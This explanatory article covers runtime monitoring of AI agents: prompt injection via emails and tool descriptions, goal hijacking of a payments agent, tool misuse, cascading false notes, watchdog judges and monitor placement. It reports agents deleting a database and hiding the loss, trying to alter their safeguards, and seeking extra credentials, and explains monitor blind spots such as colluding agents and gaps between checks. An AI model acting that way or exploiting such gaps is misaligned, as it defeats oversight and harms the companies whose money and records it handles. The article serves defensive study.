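# Runtime monitoring of AI agents: watchdog agents, trust scores and anomaly detection against goal manipulation and tool misuse

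## Runtime monitors and the failures they look for

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching an agent while it works and raising an alert when its behaviour suggests an attack or a serious mistake. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, reading its context, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. Companies connect agents to email, databases and payment systems, so a mistake can delete a record or send money to the wrong account. The monitor is a separate system that reads the record of the agent's work and looks mainly for signs that someone has altered the agent's goal, that the agent is misusing a tool, or that a false statement is spreading through later steps.

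### The agent loop, and why text can redirect it

An accounts agent at a company might read emails from suppliers, look up their invoices and prepare payments. Suppose an employee asks it to prepare payment for the invoices due this week. The software around the model assembles a context from the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's request. The model reads this context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model. The first call might search the mailbox. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and produces its next call, perhaps to look up an invoice in the accounting database. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

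The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results. A task like this one might leave twenty entries in the trace, and most monitors can use only those entries.

A language model receives everything in its context as one sequence of text, with no separate channel for instructions. A well-built database program sends commands and values separately, so a customer's name is treated as a name even if it looks like a command. Developers mark where the user's request ends and an email begins, and they train models to give weight to those marks, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep the two apart. When it sometimes fails to, the agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed in material it reads, as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

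The most detailed public catalogue of this weakness's consequences is *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (version 1.1, December 2025). It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance. *Agentic AI* lists seventeen threats to agents, with advice on each, and traces goal manipulation to the "lack of separation between data and instructions".

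Improving the model's reading of emails would help only partly. An accounts agent can't ignore every request, because supplier emails consist largely of requests to resend documents, correct amounts or update addresses, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. A fraudulent change of bank details differs from a real one in whether the sender has the authority to request it, which nobody can establish from the wording of a message. Someone has to check the request against information outside the email, such as the supplier's file or a phone call to a known number.

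Attackers can reach an agent through its tools as well as through email. Microsoft (2026) updated its list of agent failures after a year of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The update covers attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. Attackers can poison a tool's description, inject instructions from the server behind it, or use a malicious server to override the behaviour of trusted ones. An accounts agent could therefore pick up a hostile instruction from a currency converter's description before it opens any email.

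### One email, three failures

Suppose one message in the mailbox appears to come from a furniture supplier. It refers to a real invoice and contains an instruction to change its bank details before payment.

The agent reads the email and accepts the instruction. Its task was to pay the supplier what the company owes, but it is now working towards a payment into the account named in the email. This is goal manipulation, a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. If the agent writes out a plan, a new line about updating bank details may be the only visible sign.

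The agent then calls the function that edits supplier records, followed by the one that prepares a payment. The company permits it to use both, so access controls allow the calls. The arguments are correctly formatted, but the account number is wrong. Harmful use of a permitted tool is called tool misuse. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

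Finally, the agent writes in the supplier's file that the supplier confirmed the new bank details, though nobody confirmed them. The model produced the sentence because notes of this sort usually contain one like it. Next month another run reads the note, treats the details as confirmed and pays a second invoice into the same account. A separate agent that approves payments also reads the note and skips the check it would otherwise have requested. The file now holds several entries that seem to support each other but all derive from the one false note. This is a cascading hallucination, in which a model makes a false statement and later steps, memory or other agents build on it.

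TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the same order of events, from goal hijack to tool misuse to cascading failures, and adds a last link, people who trust the agent too much. In *Agentic Security*, John Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes a similar case. An assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory entry influenced that verification, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. An OWASP scenario is even closer. An attacker manipulates a business assistant into replacing a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the user trusts the answer and makes the transfer. Because the user makes the transfer, a monitor that watched only the agent's payment calls would have had nothing to flag, which is a reason for monitors to read the agent's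 messages to people too.

The sequence can also start with an agent's own error, without an attacker. An agent that wrongly reports a match between an invoice and a purchase order may go on to pay for goods that never arrived. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists errors that cascade over a run among the failures that tests of a single exchange often miss.

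Real products have failed in the first of these ways. The best-known case is EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant Sotiropoulos recounts, an email thread contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the organisation. It does this with the user's own permissions, and without the user clicking on anything.

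### How OWASP defines the threats

Four of OWASP's seventeen threats matter most for a monitor of the accounts agent. OWASP numbers them T2, T5, T6 and T13.

T6, "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", covers attacks on an agent's planning and goal-setting that let an attacker redirect its objectives and reasoning. OWASP treats it as an extension of prompt injection because an injected objective can steer many later steps as well as the next reply. The scenarios range from directly ordering the agent to ignore its original instructions to gradually injecting small sub-goals, so that the agent drifts from its task while its reasoning still looks logical. Gradual attacks should be harder to catch, at least for a monitor that compares each step only with the previous one.

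OWASP's T2, "Tool Misuse", covers attacks that use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one scenario, a booking agent calls the right tool with the wrong argument, reserving 500 seats when the customer wanted one. In another, a customer-service agent extracts valuable customer records and then emails them out. The extraction and the email could each be ordinary business, and the harm comes from combining them. OWASP says agents' ability to chain legitimate-looking actions makes detection difficult.

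The two definitions overlap because both include what OWASP calls agent hijacking, where an agent ingests hostile data and then acts on it. Both also cover only failures caused by an attacker, but a monitor should look for accidental ones too. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the company loses the money and the trace looks much the same whether someone planted the account number or the model miscopied it.

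T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", covers attacks that exploit a model's tendency to generate plausible but false information, which then spreads through systems and disrupts decisions. OWASP is somewhat inconsistent here, because the name and definition describe attacks, but the same document also describes a cascade that begins with an error that no attacker caused. In that example, one agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and the agents after it validate the reading and act on it. Memory and self-critique reinforce the falsehood within a single agent, and messages between agents spread it further.

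T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", concerns malicious or compromised agents that operate "outside normal monitoring boundaries" and execute unauthorised actions or extract data. In one scenario, a rogue agent impersonates the agent that approves payments. In another, a compromised agent passes malicious logic to every agent that reads its output. Unlike the other three, T13 requires whoever runs the monitor to have a list of the agents that should exist, because a monitor cannot assess an agent whose trace it does not receive.

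### The shorter list of December 2025

OWASP published version 1.1 of the catalogue together with a shorter document, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The shorter document presents its ten entries as a response to incidents and names an incident for most of them. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Going by the definitions, the four threats above correspond to the entries as follows.

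| Threat in version 1.1 | Closest Top 10 entry | Change in scope | Sign in the accounts example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T6, goal manipulation | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Little change | The plan gains a step to alter bank details |
| T2, tool misuse | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Little change | A permitted edit enters a wrong account number |
| T5, cascading hallucination | ASI08, Cascading Failures | Wider: any fault that spreads | Later runs rely on a confirmation that never happened |
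| T13, rogue agents | ASI10, Rogue Agents | Wider: includes an agent that drifts on its own | An unknown agent submits or approves payments |

The change from T5 to ASI08 matters most for detection. Adversa AI, a security vendor, defines a cascading failure as a single fault that propagates across agents and compounds, whether it starts as a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. A detector for T5 has to determine whether a statement is true, while one for ASI08 can instead check how far an unchecked statement has spread and what now depends on it, which is often easier to establish from a trace. The memory side of T5 is also close to ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, which covers corrupted stored information that biases an agent's later work.

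These categories are useful for checking that a monitoring plan has no gaps, but they are poor labels for individual alerts because OWASP's own documents classify the same incidents differently. Someone planted a destructive prompt in the code repository of Amazon's Q coding assistant, which the catalogue lists under supply chain attacks and Sotiropoulos and colleagues list under tool misuse. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then produced false results that hid the loss. The catalogue lists that incident under supply chain attacks, while the Top 10 lists it under rogue agents. Whether a monitor names the right category is therefore a poor measure of its performance, because experts have not settled how to classify such incidents.

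### What OWASP recommends, tried on the example

OWASP spreads its advice on monitoring across a table of threats and six "playbooks". Against goal manipulation, it recommends having another model check the agent and flag significant deviations from its goal. It also recommends "goal consistency validation", to detect and block unintended shifts in behaviour, and counting how often each agent asks to modify its goals, because repeated attempts may indicate manipulation. For tools, it recommends logging every interaction, flagging an agent that invokes the same tool repeatedly within an unusually short time, and detecting chains of commands that get round security policy. It also recommends a trust score that helps decide which of the agent's decisions a human reviewer sees first. Another trust score rates the reliability of transactions between agents, and an agent is flagged when its score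 drops suddenly after failed validations or unauthorised actions.

The second model has a fair chance of catching the fraud in the furniture supplier's email, provided that it is given both the employee's request and the edit to the supplier's record, because the employee asked for payments and nobody asked for new bank details. Goal consistency validation involves much the same comparison, although OWASP does not specify how to carry it out. The count of goal changes would probably not raise an alert, because the fraud needs only one change and the rule is triggered by repeated ones. Tool frequency would not help either, because the fraud involves only one edit and one payment among a normal week's calls. An agent with a long clean record would start the day with a high trust score and keep it until some other check failed.

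The counting measures still have uses. A flag on tool frequency can help catch an agent that suddenly sends hundreds of emails, and a falling trust score can help catch one that keeps failing small checks for weeks. But the example is an ordinary kind of fraud, and on this reading perhaps two of the five measures would detect it. OWASP's more conventional advice is to require explicit user approval for tool calls that involve financial functions. That might stop the fraud sooner, if the approver checked the account number against an independent source instead of relying on the agent's note.

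OWASP's mitigation lists give no error rates for these measures, such as how many attacks a second model misses or how often a frequency flag goes off during legitimate work. Where the lists mention thresholds, they don't specify values. That is understandable in general guidance for such varied systems, but anyone who adopts a measure has to find out how well it works.

### Four families of detector

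The recommendations fall into four families, which differ in what they compare the agent's behaviour with. A judging model, also called a watchdog agent or, by some vendors, a guardian agent, is a language model that reads part of the trace and decides whether the agent's conduct fits its task. It can weigh meaning and context, but text written by an attacker could manipulate it too. Rules compare a tool call with conditions written in advance, for instance that no payment may go to an account less than thirty days old. They are fast and predictable, but they miss anything their author did not foresee. A statistical baseline describes the agent's normal behaviour in numbers, such as calls per hour or the usual order of tools, and flags departures from it. It needs no description of the attack, but it also flags harmless new behaviour. A trust score is a running estimate of an agent's reliability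 over a longer period than the other three cover. The system updates the score from the agent's behaviour, usually through the verdicts of other detectors, and uses it to decide what the agent may do next.

### Counting errors

Most detectors give each step or run a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate work. Four quantities describe the result. They can be defined using a hypothetical month in which the accounts agent completes 10,000 runs, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor gives one verdict per run.

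| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Most alerts are therefore false, and reviewers who keep seeing false alerts tend to stop looking closely. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful, here 1%. With a lower base rate, the same monitor would have lower precision.

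Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a monitor when attacks are rare. The monitor above gets 9,782 of 10,000 runs right, or 97.8%, but a monitor that never raised an alert would get 9,900 right, or 99%.

The same quantities can be measured per step, and the results can differ greatly from those per run. Suppose a monitor judges every step and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a harmless run has twenty steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an oddly worded invoice can trigger false flags at several steps in a row, and the rate per run would then usually be lower. A claim of "1% false positives" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the rate is per step or per run.

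## What to record and where to place the monitor

Before choosing a detector, the monitor's builder must decide what to log, how much of the log the monitor reads, how often it evaluates the agent, and whether the agent waits for the result. Mistakes in these decisions can make a good detector fail. For example, if the log omits the employee's original request, no monitor can detect that nobody asked for new bank details.

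### What to log

The fraud in the accounts example leaves evidence in several places. The employee's request mentions only payments, but the tool calls include an edit to the supplier's record. The result of an earlier look-up contains the old account number. One agent writes to memory the claim that the supplier confirmed the change, and a second agent then reads it. A log must therefore contain the exact text of the request, every memory write, every message between agents, and the name, arguments and result of every tool call.

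The log should also record the source of each piece of text. The software that assembles the context can label each piece as it adds it (with the specific employee, email or database row it came from) and copy the labels to the log. An investigator who searches for the new account number will then find that it first appeared in an email from outside the company.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries advise operators to go beyond the basics and record an agent's internal reasoning and any change to its identity or privileges, according to TechInformed. For the basics, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software logs, defines a common format with fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. However, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the message history optional, so a team that accepts the defaults may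 learn only after an incident that it never kept the conversation. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions "Development", which means they may change.

### The agent's log and the operating system's record

Most of these entries come from the agent's own software, which can record the calls it makes but not all their effects. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor into a program. The agent's log shows a successful call to run a script and the operating system's record shows a process writing to a file, but neither entry looks suspicious by itself.

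Their tool records both the text passing between the agent and the model and the programs, files and network connections that the agent opens. It links the two records by tracing each process back to the agent that started it, matching model replies with events that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and finding file names or commands that appear in both. In one test, hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and a second model used these to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its goal. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%.

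The security vendor Sysdig claims that for every action an agent records in its own log, about seven processes are visible from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The product announcement, covered in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, gives no sample or method for this figure. The ratio must depend on the work. For example, an agent that compiles software starts many processes, while one that calls an online payment service may start none.

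For the accounts agent, the bank's list of transfers would probably be a more useful second record than the kernel's. Sysdig's chief technology officer argues that when an agent's report and its actions differ, "you have a detection". Comparing the agent's log with the bank's list would expose a payment that the agent failed to log, but not the furniture supplier fraud, because that payment appears in both records.

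Linking events by time and process also fails when the effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that scheduled a job for the operating system to run an hour later, and a session that wrote an instruction into a file for a separate session to read and obey. The tool gives each exchange with the model a label and attaches that label to the files and network connections the agent touches. A process that later opens a labelled file inherits the label. The tool traced both attacks to their origin and slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

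The false note in the supplier's file carries an error into later runs in much the same way. A company can get part of the benefit without kernel software by storing the run's identifier with every note an agent writes. When an agent reads next month that the supplier confirmed the details, the monitor can look up the run that wrote the note and find that it contains no reply from the supplier.

### How much of the trace to show the monitor

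The least a monitor can be shown is the current tool call. For the accounts agent, that is an edit with a correctly formatted account number, which looks the same whether the change is legitimate or fraudulent. Showing the monitor the whole history adds the missing context, but also exposes it to the attacker's email and to the agent's claim that the supplier confirmed everything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. In tests, adding the prose and the results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user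 had authorised. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This view should be enough to catch the furniture supplier fraud, since it contains both the request and the edit. But if the employee had written "pay this week's invoices and update any details that have changed", the edit would look authorised, and the monitor could not detect that the account number came from an unverified email. Anthropic accepts this loss of information about sources in return for protection against injected text. A company that makes payments might prefer to give the monitor a few facts computed by trusted software, such as where the number came from and whether anyone has verified it, without showing it the email.

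Some evidence suggests that such facts help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%, but warns that the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic.

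Context can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so a monitor that reads only the second agent's trace will treat the task as authorised by a person. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent delegates work, while the user's request is still available, and again on the second agent's full list of actions before that agent returns its results. A monitor on a separate payment agent would likewise need the employee's original request.

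### How often to check

Checking every tool call leaves the fewest gaps, but each check adds expense and delay. Anthropic reduces both by exempting tools that only read or search, and edits inside the user's project folder. A fast yes-or-no filter checks the remaining calls, and a slower check with written reasoning runs only on the calls it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

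An accounts agent could follow the same pattern, with checks on every payment, outgoing email and edit to a supplier's record, but none on searches and look-ups.

Other monitors check every few steps. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cadence* that no fixed interval suits every run. They gave a coding agent 300 real bugs from open-source projects, and it fixed 145 without a monitor. They then repeated the tasks with a monitor that offered advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 bugs the agent had failed to fix, it now fixed 23.87% with advice every 3 steps and 14.19% with advice every 15. Of the 145 it had already fixed, it fixed more than 88% again at every interval, but checking every 3 steps used 50% more tokens than checking every 15.

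Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks by how the unmonitored runs had ended, which a live monitor cannot know. Their own monitor, also called Cadence, instead estimates how the run is going. It first checks at step 5. If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, the monitor adds advice, lets the step proceed and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step, makes the agent try again and resets the interval to 5. It would check a run without serious trouble at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32.

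The main results come from an agent that fixed 17% of the bugs without a monitor.

| Schedule | Can discard a step? | Bugs fixed | Tokens per task | Checks per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 17.00% | 1.42M | – |
| Every 5 steps | No | 34.00% | 1.75M | 10.1 |
| Every 3 steps | Yes | 45.67% | 1.18M | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | Yes | 42.00% | 1.20M | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | Yes | 33.33% | 1.03M | 5.1 |
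| Adaptive (Cadence) | Yes | 42.33% | 1.03M | 5.9 |

These figures support the adaptive schedule mainly as a way to save money. A monitor that checked every 5 steps and had the same power to discard a step fixed almost as many bugs but used 17% more tokens. Checking every 3 steps fixed slightly more, though the difference could be chance. The power to discard a step seems to have mattered more for success, since an adaptive version that could only give advice fixed 35% of the bugs. The schedule did matter on a tight budget, where checking every 7 steps cost about the same as Cadence but fixed far fewer bugs.

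Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses even less compute because it calls a model only when the agent's actions match a preset pattern, such as repeating the same action. It made about two model calls per task, but in their preliminary study 35 of 152 failed tasks never triggered it. In those tasks, the agent had usually misdiagnosed the bug or written a faulty repair, and neither mistake produces an unusual pattern of actions.

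The study measured success at fixing bugs, not detection of attacks. The monitor also ran on a different and probably stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may have come from help with the programming. When the agent used a more capable model, the gain shrank from 25 percentage points to under 5. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to shorter runs, which gave the monitor fewer chances to intervene.

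An adaptive schedule is also weak against attackers, because it leaves the longest gaps between checks in runs that look healthy. The accounts agent looks healthy until it reads the fraudulent email. It then needs only two steps to edit the record and prepare the payment, and both could fall between the checks at steps 12 and 21. It would be safer to check every call that moves money or changes a supplier's record, and to keep the adaptive schedule for slower problems such as loops and gradual drift.

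### Before, alongside or after the tool call

To prevent the loss, an alert must arrive within the harm window, the time between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the harmful goal. If the accounts agent changes the supplier's bank details at 10:00 and submits the payment ten seconds later, the harm window is ten seconds.

If the monitor checks each call before it runs, the software holds the edit until the verdict arrives. If the monitor correctly blocks the edit, the old account number stays in place and no money moves. Every checked call is delayed, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on delay and cost, without figures. Even a five-second wait per verdict would matter little in a weekly payment run. A wrong block need not end the run, because Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent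 usually finds another way.

A person can make the same check. OpenAI's developer documentation describes tools that pause until someone approves or rejects the call. But people do this badly when requests are frequent. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to lose, so the gap may be smaller among people guarding their own work. Even so, the result supports asking for approval rarely. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring vendor Coralogix, makes a similar argument in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what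 they do*. He found that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, and now requires it only for actions that are irreversible or could do wide damage.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent adds almost no delay because the agent doesn't wait for it. OpenAI's software for building agents runs its checks on user input this way by default, and its documentation warns that tools may already have run when a check flags a problem. In the example, a verdict that takes 30 seconds arrives 20 seconds after the agent has submitted the payment. The company can still cancel the payment if the bank has not released the money, but someone also has to find and reverse the edit.

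Running the monitor alongside the agent, without making the agent wait, works well for mistakes that mostly waste time. If an agent keeps reading the same file, advice that arrives three steps late still prevents most of the wasted work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Meta that reads a coding agent's trace every few steps and inserts guidance whenever a verdict is ready. In a 15-day test on half of Meta's live traffic, it reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in. A judging model rated about 91% of the runs in which the monitor intervened once as recovered.

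Monitoring during the run can also catch changes that happen after an action passes its check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two placements on simulated robots. Checks before execution stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions, and the simpler systems tested did equally well. But those systems detected none of the violations that arose once an action was under way, while continuous monitoring detected 61%. A similar violation could occur if the accounts agent's payment passes its check in the morning and someone changes the supplier's record before the bank processes the payment in the afternoon.

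Reviewing a run after it ends doesn't slow the agent down, and it lets the monitor read the complete trace. OpenAI oversees its internal coding agents this way. According to IT Brief UK, its monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and sends suspicious cases to people. The article describes checks before action as only a future possibility. For the accounts agent, the value of a 30-minute review depends on how soon the bank sends the payment. If the company's payments leave in one batch at five o'clock, staff have hours to withdraw this payment. If the transfer is instant, they can only ask for the money back and correct the supplier's record before next month's invoice.

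### Separate credentials and protected logs

None of these placements helps if the agent can interfere with the monitor. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's coding agents can inspect the code behind their safeguards and in some cases try to alter it. An agent can seek access it shouldn't have even when it isn't under attack. Anthropic recorded one that encountered a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

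The monitor therefore needs its own credentials, stored where the agent cannot read them. If the two share an account, anyone who hijacks the agent also gains the monitor's access, and the payment system's records don't show which of them acted. The monitor's account should be able to read the trace and the supplier's file and to hold a payment, but not to create one. These restrictions also limit the damage if hostile text manipulates the monitor.

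The agent's access also needs limits. Coralogix places a control point between the agent and its tools, and Assaraf says the agent never receives unrestricted credentials. In the accounts example, the control point would hold the bank login and use it only after a payment had passed its check. An agent with its own login could bypass the monitor by contacting the bank directly.

The log needs similar protection, because an agent that can edit it can remove the evidence of a mistake. Replit's coding agent produced false results after deleting a database, which shows that this can happen without an attacker. The control point should write each entry as the call passes through and immediately send it to storage where the agent's account cannot change or delete anything. TechInformed notes that the Five Eyes guidance also recommends that operators hold any request to delete logs until a person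 approves it and use several independent monitoring systems to cross-check what agents report.

Protecting the log does not make its contents true. It would preserve the false note about the supplier exactly as the agent wrote it.

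## Using a second model to detect a manipulated goal

Suppose the accounts software keeps the employee's request in a protected log and holds every risky tool call until a second language model, the watchdog agent, judges whether the call fits the request. This comparison is the most direct test for a manipulated goal, because an attacker who redirects the monitored agent usually needs it to do something the employee never asked for.

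### The judging procedure

When a run starts, the software stores the employee's request word for word where the agent cannot edit it. When the agent proposes a tool call that the company wants checked, the software prompts the watchdog agent with the stored request, the tool's name and the call's arguments. The watchdog agent assesses whether the action serves the request and stays within what the employee authorised. It returns a suspicion score, often from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly malicious), with a short explanation for whoever reviews the alert. If the score is below a threshold, the call runs. Otherwise the software blocks it and raises an alert.

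The table takes three hypothetical calls through this procedure, with a threshold of 0.5 and invented scores.

| Employee's request | Proposed call | Score | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Prepare payment for this week's invoices | Replace the furniture supplier's account number | 0.9 | Correct alert |
| Prepare the payments and enter the bank details that the printing firm confirmed by phone | Replace the printing firm's account number | 0.7 | False alarm |
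| Prepare payment for this week's invoices | Pay the furniture supplier, using an account number from the email | 0.2 | Miss |

The fraudulent edit gets a high score because nobody asked for new bank details. The printing firm's edit looks much the same, and a model that associates account changes with fraud may flag it even though the employee asked for it. The same false alarm can occur if the employee mentions the bank details in a second message but the software has stored only the first. The stored goal should therefore include every later message from the employee, and nothing from anyone else.

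In the missed case, the agent doesn't change the supplier's record and instead copies the fraudulent account number into the payment. The employee asked to pay this supplier and named no account, so the call appears to serve the goal. To catch it, the watchdog agent would need to know that the number differs from the one on file, which a written rule can check more reliably.

A threshold of 0.8 would remove the false alarm and keep the correct alert, but only because the invented scores fall on either side of it. A score of 0.7 from a language model doesn't mean a 70% chance of fraud, and the same tool call may get a different score after the vendor updates the model. A company has to choose its threshold by scoring past runs whose outcomes it knows. It also has to look at how employees phrase their requests, because almost any action fits a goal as vague as "deal with the supplier emails",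 which leaves the watchdog agent little to compare the action against.

### One action or the whole history

A watchdog agent could judge each call by itself or read everything that led up to it. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares these two designs using an open-source framework for testing multi-agent systems. The one-action monitor receives a single message or tool call with no record of what came before. The guardian also receives everything the same agent has produced so far. Both run on GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model than the GPT-5.4 agents they oversee in the main test, and both block any message or call that scores 0.5 or more. An agent whose call is blocked can try another way.

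Neither prompt has a separate field for the user's request, so the experiment measures the value of history more than the value of a stored goal.

In the main test, several agents fixed different bugs in one code repository while one compromised agent also tried to insert a security flaw. The compromised agent succeeded in 72% of 50 tasks without a defence and in 12% with either judge. A warning in the agents' own instructions lowered the rate only to 64%.

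| Judge | Threshold | Successful attacks | Bugs fixed in harmless runs | Wrong blocks in 50 harmless tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 72% | 55.5% | 0 |
| One-action monitor | 0.5 | 12% | 52.0% | 27 |
| One-action monitor | 0.8 | 20% | 58.0% | 10 |
| One-action monitor | 0.9 | 30% | 59.5% | 3 |
| Guardian with history | 0.5 | 12% | 57.5% | 31 |
| Guardian with history | 0.8 | 24% | 55.0% | 5 |
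| Guardian with history | 0.9 | 32% | 59.5% | 4 |

Including the history gave no measurable advantage here, and it means processing much more text. If every step adds the same amount of text, a judge that rereads the whole history at each of 20 steps processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth, compared with 20 for a judge that sees one step at a time. Caching can reduce the repeated processing, but each judgement still includes the same amount of text.

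In Hagag and colleagues' results, the one-action monitor cut successful attacks by 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 and by 42 at 0.9, while wrong blocks fell from 27 to 3. The higher threshold therefore kept most of the security gain, although the paper says it forfeits most of it.

At the lower threshold, the one-action monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 28% per run. The agents recovered by trying other approaches, and the small change in the number of bugs fixed could be due to chance, so automatic blocking disrupts a coding agent's work fairly little. If each block also sent an alert to a person, more than a quarter of harmless runs would interrupt someone.

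Neither judge helped when two agents colluded, each making a change that looked harmless on its own. These attacks succeeded in 30% of tasks with no defence, 30% with the one-action monitor and 34% with the guardian. The guardian keeps a separate history for each agent, so it never evaluates the two changes together. The accounts example has a similar gap if one agent edits supplier records and another approves payments. A judge that reads both traces might close it, but the comparison did not include one.

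The judges did better when a user directly asked browser agents for harmful actions. On the most vulnerable model tested, Qwen3-235B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 36% to 10% with the one-action monitor and 9% with the guardian. The model also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 94.2% to 84.6% with the monitor and 82.7% with the guardian, though with only 52 harmless tasks these drops could be due to chance. Delay was a clearer drawback in a test with a time limit, where waiting for the monitor left agents with roughly 40% of their turns.

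The published comparison covers misuse, compromised agents and collusion, but not prompt injection, so its figures may not apply to an agent misled by an email. Its attacks also followed fixed templates, so Hagag and colleagues expect the defences to look stronger than they would against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Training a judge on matched examples

A general model that judges from a prompt can make far more errors of one kind than the other. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small general model, recognised 98.9% of safe actions but only 22.2% of unsafe ones. An earlier judge built on the same model recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. With StepGuard, they tried to train a judge of the same size, 4 billion parameters, that makes fewer errors of both kinds.

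Their data generator first writes a run that goes wrong at one chosen step. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the danger and finishes the task another way. For the accounts agent, all three versions would contain the same request and fraudulent email, and would differ only in whether the agent edits the supplier's record, declines, or pays the account already on file. A judge can't separate them by spotting a suspicious email, so it has to look at what the agent does.

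The generator also writes an unrelated harmless run with the same tools, such as one in which the employee actually requested the edit. This makes the judge less likely to treat a tool's name as evidence of fraud. Automatic checks discard most of the output. In a batch of prompt-injection examples, they kept 1,630 of 5,250 groups, or 31%.

Training begins with 3,000 examples that StepGuard learns to imitate. After this stage it recognised 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it was still too suspicious. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 4,000 more examples. StepGuard writes eight answers to each case, and an answer earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the right kind of risk. The training procedure turns each reward *r* into an advantage *A*, which determines how strongly the answer changes the model:

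*A* = (*r* − average reward of the eight answers) / their standard deviation

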